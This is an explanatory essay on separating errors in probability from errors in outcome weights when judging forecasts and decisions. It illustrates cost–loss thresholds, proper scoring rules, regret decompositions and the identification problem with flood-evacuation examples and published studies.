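# Separating belief error from preference error in expert forecasts and decisions

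## Beliefs, outcome weights and the loss from a forecast

A decision under uncertainty depends on how probable the decision-maker thinks each outcome is and how bad she thinks it would be. An error in either judgment can lead to the same decision, but the remedies differ. Better information helps someone whose probabilities are wrong, but does little for someone who has the probabilities right and misjudges how much each outcome matters. Researchers have tried to separate the two errors in bail judges, central bankers and economic forecasters, and more recently in people who forecast the risks of artificial intelligence.

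Suppose two county officials, Ruiz and Holt, both decide not to order an evacuation along the river on a night of heavy rain. Ruiz thinks a flood is unlikely. Holt thinks a flood is quite possible, but he considers a needless evacuation very harmful and will not risk one. An observer who sees only their inaction cannot tell these reasons apart.

Officials give both kinds of reason, sometimes for the same flood. PBS's *Texas officials face scrutiny over lack of evacuation orders before deadly flooding* reports that Kerr County's top elected official said "nobody saw this coming" after the July 2025 flood in the Texas Hill Country. WTOP's *Texas Hill Country floods test new warning systems* (2026) reports that local officials also said they had been reluctant to "cry wolf". In Honolulu in March 2026, the order to evacuate two towns came at about 5:30 in the morning, when residents were already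 wading through chest-deep water. WTOP's *Honolulu Council Criticizes Slow City Response To North Shore Flooding* (2026) reports that the mayor called the weather "wildly unpredictable", while the city's managing director spoke of deciding while knowing that others would call the order premature.

Holt's worry is reasonable, because an evacuation can itself kill many people. About 3.5 million people took to the roads before Hurricane Rita in 2005, and Texas Public Radio's *Hurricanes routinely threaten the Texas coast* (2026) puts the deaths in that evacuation at 107, against six Texans killed by the storm. Those six deaths are weak evidence of the harm Rita would have done if everyone had stayed, since so many people had left and the hurricane then turned away from Galveston.

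### The two-error decision

A person's *belief* is the probability she gives to an outcome. Her *outcome weight*, also called her "preference" or "value", is how bad she counts one outcome or error relative to another. The smallest decision that involves both has two possible acts, ordering the evacuation or not, and two possible states of the world, flood or no flood. The two possible errors are a needless action, with loss *a*, and a missed event, with loss *b*.

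Each loss is the difference between the results of the wrong act and the right act in the same circumstances. So *b* counts only the extra harm from people being at home, and excludes the damage the flood would have done even if the town had been empty.

The *expected loss* of an act is the average of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. If the flood has probability p, ordering the evacuation has an expected loss of (1 − p)a, because the order is a mistake only when no flood comes. Not ordering it has an expected loss of pb. Acting is the better choice when pb is larger than (1 − p)a, which rearranges to

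p > a/(a + b).

The right-hand side is the *action threshold*. It depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*, so a person who doubles both acts exactly as before.

Meteorologists usually write the same rule in another way. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) suppose that protection costs C whether or not the event comes, and that an unprotected victim loses L if it does. A warning is then worthwhile when p exceeds C/L, which is the same rule with a = C and b = L − C. They use Aesop's shepherd boy as an example. If six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10, an alarm costs $60, while losing three sheep at $200 each costs $600, so the boy should cry wolf when the probability of a wolf exceeds 10%. Even if he follows this rule correctly, up to nine in ten of his alarms could be false.

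The rule does not require consequences to be measured in money. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson lists two apparent deficiencies of the cost–loss model: it needs consequences expressed as numbers, and it assumes a user who cares only about long-run average expense. He introduces utility to address both. On that reading, *a* and *b* can include deaths or the embarrassment of an empty shelter.

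The rule has a second form that makes the two ingredients easier to see. The *log-odds* of p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero at 50% and negative below it. Since p > a/(a + b) is the same condition as p/(1 − p) > a/b, taking logarithms gives

ln[p/(1 − p)] + ln(b/a) > 0.

A person acts when the belief term and the outcome-weight term add up to more than zero. Suppose Ruiz puts the chance of a flood at 2% and considers a missed flood 19 times as bad as a needless evacuation, while Holt puts the chance at 20% and considers a missed flood only three times as bad.

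| | Probability of flood | b/a | Action threshold | Log-odds of p | ln(b/a) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz | 2% | 19 | 5% | −3.89 | 2.94 | −0.95 |
| Holt | 20% | 3 | 25% | −1.39 | 1.10 | −0.29 |

Both sums are below zero, so neither official orders an evacuation. If both accept a forecast of 20%, Ruiz's sum rises to about 1.56 and she orders the evacuation. Holt still does not, because he already believed 20%. If the state instead pays enough of the bill to halve the cost of a needless evacuation, Holt gives the order but Ruiz, who still puts the probability of a flood at 2%, does not. Each official responds to a change in the term that was keeping his or her sum below zero. Their initial decisions alone don't show which term that was, since either can make the sum low. Another way to find out is to ask the officials for their probabilities.

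### Regret

To say how much a decision cost, one needs a standard to measure it against. *Regret* is the expected loss of the action taken minus the expected loss of the best available action, with both computed from the probability and the outcome weights that the analyst takes as correct: the *reference probability* and *reference weight*. In the two-error decision the wrong act has a regret of

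(a + b) × |p − a/(a + b)|,

where *p*, *a* and *b* now carry their reference values. The right act has a regret of zero. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (2026) states the result on a scale where a + b = 1, so that a wrong act costs exactly the distance between the true probability and the threshold. A mistake in a close case is cheap. It becomes expensive when the probability lies far to one side of the threshold.

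Let the reference probability be 20% and the reference ratio 19, with a needless evacuation costing one unit. Staying put then has an expected loss of 0.2 × 19 = 3.8 units, and evacuating one of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The regret is 3 units, the same for Ruiz and Holt, because they did the same thing. Yet Ruiz had the reference weight and the wrong probability, and Holt had the reference probability and the wrong weight. (An official who was off on both would leave a total that still had to be divided between the two errors.)

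Regret in this sense differs from being sorry afterwards. An official who leaves people at home because the well-founded probability of a flood is 1%, below her 5% threshold for evacuating, has no regret even if the river floods that night. Some papers define regret differently. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) measures it from a baseline of perfect prediction, so even the best possible forecaster has some regret whenever the outcome is uncertain. That is a sensible way to rank classifiers, but when used to judge a person, it counts the unpredictability of the weather as her error.

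People can disagree about which reference probability to use, as the Honolulu hearing showed. The National Weather Service had predicted far less rain for that night than fell, which supports the mayor's case. But a council member pointed out that one stream had surged two feet at 8:25 the evening before, and the head of emergency management replied that his staff were off duty and not watching that gauge. Although the officials' beliefs are the same either way, their belief error looks small if the reference is what the city knew, and larger if it is what the city would have known had someone been watching.

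### The score of a forecast and the cost of a decision

The loss from a forecast can mean two things. One is a penalty on the stated probability, calculated once the outcome is known. The other is the harm that results from a decision someone bases on the forecast.

The most common penalty comes from Glenn Brier of the U.S. Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a scoring scheme that would give forecasters no reason for "playing the system" by forecasting something other than what they expected. He took the difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the class of weather occurred, 0 if it did not), squared it, summed over the classes and averaged over the occasions. On his scale, 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst score. In his example of ten rain forecasts, the forecaster scored 0.19. Someone who said 30% every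 time, the actual frequency of rain, would have scored 0.42. For a yes/no event, the two classes contribute equally, and many later writers keep just one of them. The *Brier score* is then (q − y)², where q is the stated probability and y is 1 or 0. This version runs from 0 to 1.

Why squares? Suppose a forecaster believes p and states q. The Brier score she expects is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

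which is smallest when q = p. She does best by saying what she thinks. With the plain distance between q and y this fails: someone who believes 20% expects a penalty of 0.32 if she says so and only 0.20 if she says zero. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general definition. A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes, and *strictly proper* if any other report gives her a worse one. (They treat scores as rewards to maximise, so their signs run the other way.)

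The two senses of loss are closely related, and their relation shows where outcome weights enter the Brier score, which seems to have none. Suppose many users rely on the same forecast q, each with a different threshold c for acting, and with costs scaled so that a needless action costs c and a missed event costs 1 − c. If the event does not occur, the users with thresholds below q have acted needlessly, and their costs, added up over the thresholds from 0 to q, total q²/2. If it does occur, the users with thresholds above q have missed it, and their costs total (1 − q)²/2. Doubling either total gives the Brier score for that outcome.

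*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) presents this as a case of Mark Schervish's theorem that every sufficiently regular proper score for a yes/no event is a weighted sum of such decision costs. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score penalises a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. It weights threshold c in proportion to 1/[c(1 − c)], so errors at extreme thresholds count far more heavily. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) describes a proper score as a portfolio of future yes/no decisions for someone who does not yet know which she will face.

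Anyone who chooses a score therefore also chooses a mix of thresholds, and so a mix of outcome weights, that may not suit the decision at hand. Flores and colleagues respond to a complaint from medical statisticians that the Brier score averages over thresholds no clinician would consider. They propose averaging over only the plausible range, for instance from 5% to 20%.

Ruiz's 2% against a reference of 20% adds (0.18)², or about 0.03, to her expected Brier score. Holt adds nothing to his if he states his 20%. The score reflects her error but not his, though both left the same people by the same river. It also penalizes Ruiz for an error that would not affect many users. Someone with a threshold of 50% does the same thing at 2% as at 20%. A wrong probability harms a user only when her threshold lies between the stated figure and the reference.

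The Brier score is commonly split into uncertainty, calibration and resolution. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) reviews and extends this split. The split divides only belief error and does not separate beliefs from outcome weights.

A forecaster who says only "yes" or "no" has mixed beliefs with outcome weights. Roulston and Smith observe that such a forecast contains an assumption about its users' costs, whereas a stated probability lets users decide for themselves.

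### When a weight is mistaken

We can check a probability against what happens, at least over many cases, but we can't determine by counting floods whether Holt should give a missed flood a weight of 19 rather than 3.

An official who holds back warnings for fear of crying wolf may be acting on a belief rather than an outcome weight. He is predicting that people who sit through a false alarm will ignore the next warning, and that prediction may be false. Roulston and Smith model this effect by letting compliance fall as the warning threshold falls. In their simplest version, where all forecast probabilities are equally common and protection is cheap, the best threshold is about 58%, although the plain cost–loss rule would have the forecaster warn at almost any probability. That is close to the 60% that the UK Met Office then used for its early warnings of severe weather. Under the assumptions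 they think closer to extreme weather, with confident forecasts rare and users quite intolerant of false alarms, the higher threshold saves less than 5% of the expected cost. After Kerr County sent out its alerts in July 2026, one Kerrville resident told the Associated Press that people would rather "err on the side of too much". Her comment is the kind of evidence that bears on the official's prediction, although she is one person speaking a year after a disaster.

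If a true difference in weight remains, anyone who calls it mistaken has to say by what standard. Three standards are in use.

**A legal mandate**, in a statute or an official policy, may set the relative weight of the two errors. An official who applies a different ratio then makes an error in his job, whatever his private views. Flores and colleagues note that scoring a sentencing tool by its accuracy treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad, which conflicts with most legal frameworks. But mandates seldom specify a number, so the analyst usually has to supply one.

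A person's weights can be judged against their own considered values. Holt may agree, when no flood threatens, that a drowned family matters far more than a week of complaints, and still have decided on the night to avoid the complaints. The weight he used then departs from his own standard. A patient's own values are also the natural standard for decisions about their care. In screening for prostate cancer, a miss can mean death and a false alarm can lead to needless treatment that leaves a man impotent. Patients differ in how they weigh these harms without any of them being wrong, so a doctor who applies one ratio to all of them will use the wrong ratio for some.

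**The evaluator's values.** In this approach, the analyst supplies the outcome weights and uses them to evaluate other people's forecasts. In *The Value in Probabilities for Aerodrome Forecasts*, Keith and Mason did this with Australian forecasters who had to say whether the weather at an airport would fall below the minimum used in deciding how much fuel a plane carries. For a flight from Singapore to Melbourne, Qantas estimated that a false alarm cost $1,390 and a miss $10,535, which gives a probability threshold of 0.117 for forecasting bad weather. From the forecasters' hits and false alarms, Keith and Mason inferred that those in Melbourne were using a threshold of about 0.02. They behaved as if a miss were 49 times as bad as a false alarm, whereas Qantas's figures make it about 7.6 times as bad. The forecast errors cost $231 per flight on average, and using Qantas's threshold would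 have reduced that to $128.

Some of this was belief error, because the forecasters' stated probabilities also ran too high. Keith and Mason estimate that a forecaster told to use a threshold of 0.117 would in effect act at about 0.07. The cost would still be $135, so nearly all of the saving comes from moving the threshold. They attribute the caution to how the forecasters saw the consequences of a miss. This explanation fits the numbers, but the numbers alone are not enough to establish it.

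But this conclusion applies only to that flight. For a short flight from Sydney into the same airport, the threshold was 0.008, or 0.8%, so a forecaster who waits for 2% is not cautious enough. The same forecaster is too cautious for the first flight, even though the two planes may land at the same hour.

The three standards can lead to different judgments of the same person. If Holt's county has a policy that puts lives far ahead of expense, he breaches it. Yet he may be acting on values he would defend, and an evaluator who has just read about Rita might side with him. If the parties haven't agreed on a standard, there is no basis for calling either Ruiz or Holt mistaken, but one can still describe how they differ. Ruiz counts a missed flood as 19 needless evacuations and Holt counts it as three, so at a 20% chance of a flood she would evacuate people and he would not.

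## Splitting the regret from one decision

Ruiz and Holt each made only one error, so all of each one's regret comes from that error. When an official gets both the probability and the outcome weights wrong, an analyst can divide the regret between the two errors in more than one way.

R(p, w) is the regret from acting on the official's belief p and outcome weights w, calculated using the reference values p* and w*. The *belief component* is R(p, w*), the regret when only the probability is mistaken. The *preference component* is R(p*, w), the regret when only the weights are mistaken. The *interaction* is the remainder, R(p, w) − R(p, w*) − R(p*, w). Biewen (2012), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, proposes the same three-part split for any change that has two causes, such as a change in the distribution of wages.

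Suppose the reference probability of a flood is 10%, the loss from a needless evacuation is 1, and the reference loss from a missed flood is 20. Evacuating then has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and staying put has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2, so an official who refuses to evacuate has a regret of 2 − 0.9 = 1.1. The reference action threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. Three officials face this decision, and each is wrong about both the probability of a flood and the loss from a missed one.

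| | Probability of flood | b | Own threshold | Decision | Belief component | Preference component | Interaction | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lind | 3% | 5 | 16.7% | Stay | 1.1 | 1.1 | −1.1 | 1.1 |
| Okafor | 6% | 10 | 9.1% | Stay | 0 | 0 | +1.1 | 1.1 |
| Sousa | 3% | 50 | 2.0% | Evacuate | 1.1 | 0 | −1.1 | 0 |

Either of Lind's errors would have been enough to keep people at home. If a hydrologist persuades her that the chance of a flood is 10%, she still keeps them at home, because her threshold is 16.7%. If the county instead instructs her to count a missed flood as 20, her threshold drops to 4.8%, but she still keeps them at home because she believes the chance of a flood is only 3%. Her two components therefore add up to twice what she lost, and the interaction of −1.1 corrects for the double counting.

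Okafor would have evacuated if he had used either the right probability or the right weights, so the harm required both errors. In a similar example, Biewen says it is nonsensical to ask what percentage each of two people contributed to something they could achieve only by joint effort.

Sousa makes the best decision even though she underrates the chance of a flood, because she overrates the harm of missing one by enough to make up for it. Her interaction is −1.1, like Lind's, but in her case it reflects two errors that actually cancel. If the county corrects her weights but not her probability, she stops evacuating and her regret rises from zero to 1.1.

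### The order of correction

Many analysts prefer two shares that add up to the total regret. They correct one error, attribute the resulting drop in regret to it, and attribute the rest to the other error. The shares then depend on which error they correct first.

| | Belief first | Weights first | Average of the two orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lind | belief 0, weights 1.1 | belief 1.1, weights 0 | belief 0.55, weights 0.55 |
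| Okafor | belief 1.1, weights 0 | belief 0, weights 1.1 | belief 0.55, weights 0.55 |
| Sousa | belief 0, weights 0 | belief 1.1, weights −1.1 | belief 0.55, weights −0.55 |

An analyst who considers Lind's probability and her weights in turn will attribute all the regret to whichever comes second. Biewen proves that, for any number of causes, the order makes no difference if and only if all the interactions are zero.

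Keith and Mason thought the Melbourne airport forecasters could save $103 per flight, with $96 coming from moving the threshold while the probabilities still ran too high, and $7 from then correcting the probabilities. This split uses the weights-first order. Correcting the probabilities first might give different shares, but calculating them would require the cost of a forecaster with accurate probabilities and the old outcome weights.

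The last column of the table is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game. It averages each error's contribution over every possible order. With two errors, each gets its own component plus half the interaction. *Two Types of Tertiarization* (2026), which uses the method to explain the growth of services in 76 economies, describes it as the only attribution that does not depend on order, treats the components symmetrically and adds up exactly. Audoly, McGee and colleagues recommend it in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (2025) as a simple and convenient alternative to decompositions that depend on order or fail to add up.

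Averaging is convenient, but the equal split comes from the requirement of symmetry, not from anything the officials believed or wanted. Lind and Okafor both get shares of 0.55 and 0.55, even though a better forecast would have changed Okafor's decision but would not have helped Lind. Anyone deciding whether to pay for that forecast needs to know the regret under each combination of right and wrong inputs, which the average does not show.

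### Partial evacuations

A single yes-or-no decision exaggerates these effects, since any error either changes the decision or has no effect. Suppose instead that an official can evacuate a fraction x of the area at risk. The loss is ax² if no flood comes and b(1 − x)² if one does. Full evacuation and no evacuation then lead to the same losses as before, but needlessly evacuating half the area causes a quarter of the loss of needlessly evacuating all of it.

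An official who believes p expects a loss of bp(1 − x)² + a(1 − p)x². She makes it as small as possible by choosing

x = bp/[bp + a(1 − p)].

To find her regret, compute the expected loss again with the reference values and subtract the smallest loss available. Completing the square leaves

R = W*(x − x*)², where W* = b*p* + a*(1 − p*)

and x* is the fraction that the reference values recommend. In the flood example W* is 2 + 0.9 = 2.9, and x* is 2/2.9, or about 69%.

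| | Fraction evacuated | Belief component | Preference component | Interaction | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lind | 13% | 0.274 | 0.321 | +0.301 | 0.896 |
| Okafor | 39% | 0.048 | 0.077 | +0.136 | 0.261 |
| Sousa | 61% | 0.274 | 0.072 | −0.327 | 0.020 |

(Rounding leaves Sousa's row 0.001 short.)

The interaction between Lind's two errors has changed sign, although her beliefs and weights are the same as before. In the yes-or-no case, her second error added no harm because the first had already kept everyone at home. Here, each error further reduces the number of people evacuated, and the loss grows with the square of the shortfall.

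The square is where the cross term comes from. Let u be the change in x that the belief error causes by itself, and v the change that the weight error causes by itself. If the two changes simply added up, the regret would be

W*(u + v)² = W*u² + W*v² + 2W*uv.

The first two terms are the belief and preference components. The third is positive when both errors move x in the same direction and negative when they move it in opposite directions, as Sousa's do. For Lind, u is −0.307 and v is −0.333, which gives a cross term of 0.593. Her actual interaction is about half that because x cannot fall below zero, so each further error lowers it less. Together, her two errors lower x by 0.556 rather than 0.640.

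So beliefs and weights can be perfectly separable as influences on what a person does, even though the losses they cause are not separable. The log-odds of x is the sum used earlier for Ruiz and Holt, ln[p/(1 − p)] + ln(b/a), which has no interaction term. The interaction appears when we turn that sum into an action and the action into a loss.

### The gap between two people

Often there is no agreed reference, and we want to know why two people differ. We can then use one as the standard for the other. We give Holt Ruiz's probability, keep his weights the same, and see how far he moves towards her. The same swap works for two people who disagree about AI policy.

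Demographers and economists have long made such swaps between groups. *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2023) traces the practice to the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa. In 1955 she published a way to divide the difference between two groups' rates, such as death rates, into a part due to the groups' make-up (one may be older) and a part due to different rates among people of the same kind. Her split has two forms. One keeps the interaction as a third part, and the other removes it by averaging the two groups, which for a simple rate gives the same answer as averaging over both orders. Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a regression version in 1973, and Oaxaca applied his to the wage gap between men and women.

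On the log-odds scale, the difference between Ruiz and Holt splits the same way whether we swap their probabilities or their preferences first. Her sum was −0.95 and his was −0.29, a difference of −0.66. Her lower probability contributes −2.51, and her greater concern about a missed flood contributes +1.85.

Regret is harder to split, because the effect of a better probability depends on the weights used with it. In the partial evacuation, Okafor's regret is 0.261 and Sousa's is 0.020, though his 6% is closer to the reference than her 3%. If both officials used Okafor's weights, his better probability would reduce regret by 0.335. If both used Sousa's, it would reduce regret by only 0.005, because someone who cares as much about a missed flood as she does will evacuate most people at either probability.

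Reversing the direction of the comparison can even change a component's sign. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, looked for such reversals in records of intensive-care patients. In 139 subsets of the data, they estimated how much of the difference in hospital deaths between men and women came from their condition on admission. Among patients with moderately raised heart rates, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men. Condition on admission added 2.1 points to that gap when women were the reference group, but subtracted 0.7 points when men were.

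The second figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. With ordinary linear regression, 27 of the 139 subsets showed a reversal, but only two of the reversals were significant at the 5% level, so most could be noise. With TabPFN, a large pretrained model, 76 subsets showed a reversal, 19 of them significantly. Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both directions, and they warn that a Shapley average of two components with opposite signs hides the reversal.

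A reversal can arise without any noise, as in Sousa's case. Raising her probability from 3% to 10% would remove a regret of 0.274 if her weights were correct. With her actual weights, it would make her evacuate too many people and raise her regret from 0.020 to 0.072.

Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, found something similar when she studied changes in the share of couples with the same level of education in five countries. She divided each change between people's preferences and the supply of partners at each level. In Romania between 1977 and 1992, the change in preferences by itself lowered the share. Adding the interaction to preferences, as a sequential split may do, makes the effect positive. In the American and Portuguese data, the choice of method hardly mattered. Naszodi therefore favours keeping the interaction separate, and compares it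 to instant coffee, which needs both powder and water.

Keeping it separate removes the dependence on order, but the split still depends on the starting point, because both components measure changes from some base. For one official's regret, the base is the reference pair p* and w*, which the analyst has already had to defend. If two people have not agreed on a standard, there is no better reason to use one as the base than the other, so it is safest to give the split both ways.

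### The weights inside the belief component

The belief component, R(p, w*), depends on w* as well as on how wrong a person's probability is. For example, an official might say 3% when the reference is 10%. If the loss from a missed flood is 20, her error produces a regret of 1.1, as it did for Lind. If the loss is only 5, her error produces no regret, because staying put is the right decision at 10% too. It also produces none if the loss is 50, because then even 3% is enough to make her evacuate. Her error matters only when the loss from a missed flood is between 9 and about 32.

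One response is to average over many possible weights, with each user's two losses again scaled to add up to 1. If the forecast q is below p*, it misleads the users whose thresholds t lie in between, and each has a regret of p* − t. Adding this up over all thresholds, counted equally, gives

∫ (p* − t) dt from q to p* = (p* − q)²/2,

which is half the squared error. A forecast that is too high gives the same result. The expected Brier score, less the part that no forecaster can avoid, is twice this average, so even this measure of belief error assumes an even spread of outcome weights.

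Schervish (1989) proved in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* that a proper score can be written as a weighted sum of losses at single thresholds. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) likewise expresses the regret under a proper score as a weighted sum of the regrets at those thresholds.

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, reads the weights as describing the decisions a person expects to face. The weight on a threshold is the chance of meeting a decision with that threshold, multiplied by what would be at stake. Suppose a bookmaker will offer you a bet that pays $2 if it rains, at a price drawn uniformly between $0 and $2. Then the Brier score is the right one for your forecast of rain. The logarithmic score suits someone who expects important decisions at very low or very high probabilities.

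Levinstein's own example, the chance that his house will burn down in the next year, fits neither. He would pay far more for insurance at 1% than at 0.01%, so errors near zero matter a lot. But he would act the same whether the chance was one in a million or one in ten million, and the logarithmic score would still count that difference.

These choices can change which of two forecasters ranks higher. Suppose the reference probability is again 10%, one forecaster says 3%, and another says 20%. The table shows how much each forecaster's expected penalty exceeds that of a forecaster who says 10%, first on the two scores and then as regret in the yes-or-no evacuation decision.

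| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Regret if b* = 20 | Regret if b* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.0049 | 0.053 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.0100 | 0.037 | 0 | 0.4 |

The forecaster who said 3% did better on the Brier score, while the one who said 20% did better on the logarithmic score. A county that assigns a loss of 20 to a missed flood should prefer the 20% forecast, which leads it to evacuate. Given the same two forecasts, a county that assigns a loss of 5 should prefer the 3% forecast, because the 20% forecast would send people onto the roads when they should stay at home.

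*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) reports that the Brier and logarithmic scores also rank the real forecasts of two systems, ASSA and MCSTAT, in opposite orders. For models that predict risk, *Weighted Brier Score* (2024), like Flores and colleagues, favours a score that gives more weight to the thresholds relevant to the decision.

### Acting on one's own beliefs and weights

So far every official has chosen the best action given her own beliefs and weights, but people don't always manage this. An official who puts the chance of a flood at 10%, and considers a missed flood as bad as 20 needless evacuations, should order an evacuation. If she works out the threshold wrongly, or is too tired to work it out, she may leave people at home. Her regret is then 1.1, but its belief and preference components are both zero.

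We can add a fourth part to the split for this, equal to the regret of what Lind actually did minus R(p, w), the regret of the choice that was best according to her own p and w. It can be negative. If Lind misreads her instructions and orders the evacuation by mistake, her slip cancels her other two errors and lowers her regret by 1.1.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, have a more detailed list for laboratory experiments. They follow the steps a rational person would take and name the loss that can arise at each one:

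- *Prior loss* comes from starting with a different probability from the one the researchers assume.
- *Receiver loss* comes from failing to extract the information in a chart or a prediction.
- *Updating loss* comes from combining that information wrongly with the starting probability.
- *Optimization loss* comes from failing to choose the best act given the beliefs one has ended up with. It includes lapses of attention and slips in reporting an answer.

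The first three would all count here as belief error. There is no entry for mistaken outcome weights because, in a laboratory, the researchers set the weights through the payments they offer. A participant who ignores the payments and follows her own values would appear to optimize badly or to have misunderstood the task.

Researchers can attribute a loss to any of these steps only if the participants could have worked out the best answer. Hullman and colleagues therefore require that participants know the possible acts, the possible states of the world and how the researchers will score each combination. Participants also need enough information to reach the right probability. Either the display gives it directly, or they need a starting probability and need to know how the display relates to what happens.

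In their example study, people decide whether to book a flight that may be delayed. Under one scoring rule, a participant gains $0.50 for booking a punctual flight and loses $1 for booking a delayed one. She loses $0.50 for turning down a punctual flight and gains $0.80 for turning down a delayed one. She should therefore refuse any flight whose chance of delay is above about 36%. Under a simpler rule, both errors cost $0.50 and the threshold is 50%. Someone who thinks the chance of delay is 40% should refuse the flight under the first rule and book it under the second, so her booking is not evidence of bias if nobody has told her the rule.

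Telling her the rule isn't enough either. In the simpler version, participants see an AI model's prediction and its confidence score, and are told that the model is right 80% of the time. They aren't told how common delays are, or how likely the model is to be right when it predicts one. Even a perfectly rational participant could not work out the chance of a delay from that information. So if participants follow bad advice from the model, the researchers cannot conclude that they rely on it too much.

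Many published experiments have this fault. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of decisions made with the help of AI, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best response in at least one version of the experiment, and only seven did so in every version. In 25 of them, the researchers scored the answers by a different rule from the one they used to reward participants. The sample covers papers from 2018 to 2021 in computing venues, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. The studies can still show that one display led to better results than another, but not which step went wrong.

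Even a well-designed experiment tests both how participants make decisions and whether they understood their instructions, which they may not even have read. Hullman and colleagues suggest asking people for their probabilities as well as their decisions, and rewarding the stated probabilities using a proper scoring rule. An analyst can then work out what each person should have done given the probability she stated. If she did something else, and the payments fixed how much each outcome counted, she either chose badly or misunderstood the task. Outside the laboratory, nobody has fixed those weights, so the same mismatch could equally mean that she was following her own values, and her choices alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

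## Why choices alone do not separate probabilities from weights

Even if an official always acts in the best way given her own beliefs and outcome weights, an analyst can't work out those beliefs and weights just by watching what she does.

Baird puts the chance of a flood at 1% and considers a missed flood 99 times as bad as a needless evacuation. Nolan puts the chance at 10% and considers a missed flood nine times as bad. Baird's log-odds of −4.60 and log weight ratio of 4.60 add up to zero, and so do Nolan's −2.20 and 2.20. Only the sum affects what they do, so their choices still match when circumstances change. If they can evacuate part of the area, both evacuate half of it. If the state pays half the cost of a needless evacuation, both evacuate two-thirds. If a river gauge gives a warning that is eight times as likely on a flood night as on any other, both evacuate 89%.

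As with Ruiz and Holt, either error can produce the same regret. If the reference probability is 10% and the reference losses are 99 for a missed flood and 1 for a needless evacuation, evacuating half the area has a regret of 1.875. Baird's regret comes entirely from a mistaken probability and Nolan's entirely from mistaken weights, but the analyst cannot tell from their conduct which error each made.

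### The general result

The same difficulty arises with any number of states of the world, provided that a person may value the same result differently in different states. Economists call this *state-dependent utility*. A thousand dollars may be worth more to a family whose house has just flooded than to the same family in a dry house. (Utility is the opposite of loss, so higher is better.)

Let m(s) be the probability that a person gives to state s, and let u_s(x) be the utility of result x to her in that state. An *act* f leads to the result f(s) in state s. She ranks acts by their expected utility, the sum of m(s)u_s(f(s)) over all the states. Now take any other probabilities n(s), where neither m nor n gives any state a probability of zero, and rescale the utilities in each state:

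v_s = [m(s)/n(s)] × u_s.

Someone with probabilities n and utilities v gives the act f an expected utility of

Σ n(s)v_s(f(s)) = Σ n(s)[m(s)/n(s)]u_s(f(s)) = Σ m(s)u_s(f(s)),

which is the figure we started with. She therefore ranks every act in the same order as before. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, calls this the identification problem. A quantity is *identified* if the data and the stated assumptions are compatible with only one value of it. Here the data are compatible with any probabilities that leave no state out.

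The step from Baird to Nolan is an example. The probability of a flood rises from 1% to 10%, so the loss from a missed flood shrinks by a factor of ten, from 99 to 9.9. The probability of no flood falls from 99% to 90%, so the loss from a needless evacuation rises from 1 to 1.1. Dividing 9.9 by 1.1 gives Nolan's ratio of nine.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) explains that a person may place a high value on some state because she thinks it likely or because she cares a lot about what happens in it. Observing more of her choices does not help distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same choice in every situation she could face.

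### Aumann's letter to Savage

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory derives a person's probabilities from her choices among bets. The standard objection to it goes back to Aumann's *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). In Baccelli's version, from *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015), a surgeon's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He knows the procedure, so she has good reason to want his estimate of her chances. She asks a decision theorist to find it by offering him bets on the outcome.

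If she lives, a sum of $x is worth x to him. If she dies, the same sum may be worth a different amount to him, and Baccelli works through four possibilities.

| If his wife dies, the husband | Worth of $x to him then | His probability that she survives | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| becomes more cautious | √x | 50% | No consistent answer |
| gives up worldly things | −x | 67% | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
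| no longer cares about anything | the same for every x | 50% | She is certain to survive |
| enjoys everything half as much | x/2 | 50% | She has a 67% chance |

The cautious husband would rather win $100 if the operation succeeds and a one-in-five draw also comes up than win $100 if the operation fails. When the prize is $9, his preference reverses. This breaks one of Savage's rules, and the husband who gives up worldly things breaks another, so the theorist can see that something is wrong in both cases. The last two husbands follow all of Savage's rules, so the theorist gives the wife a wrong probability with no sign that it is wrong.

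In another of Baccelli's examples, which is closer to ordinary forecasting, a local expert believes that a certain candidate will win an election, but she thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no payment could matter to her afterwards. Money would be equally worthless to anyone after human extinction. She sees no point in betting on him, so her bets suggest that she thinks he can't win. Baccelli concludes that choices show only one thing about a person's beliefs, which is that she gives a probability above zero to any event whose payoffs affect what she chooses.

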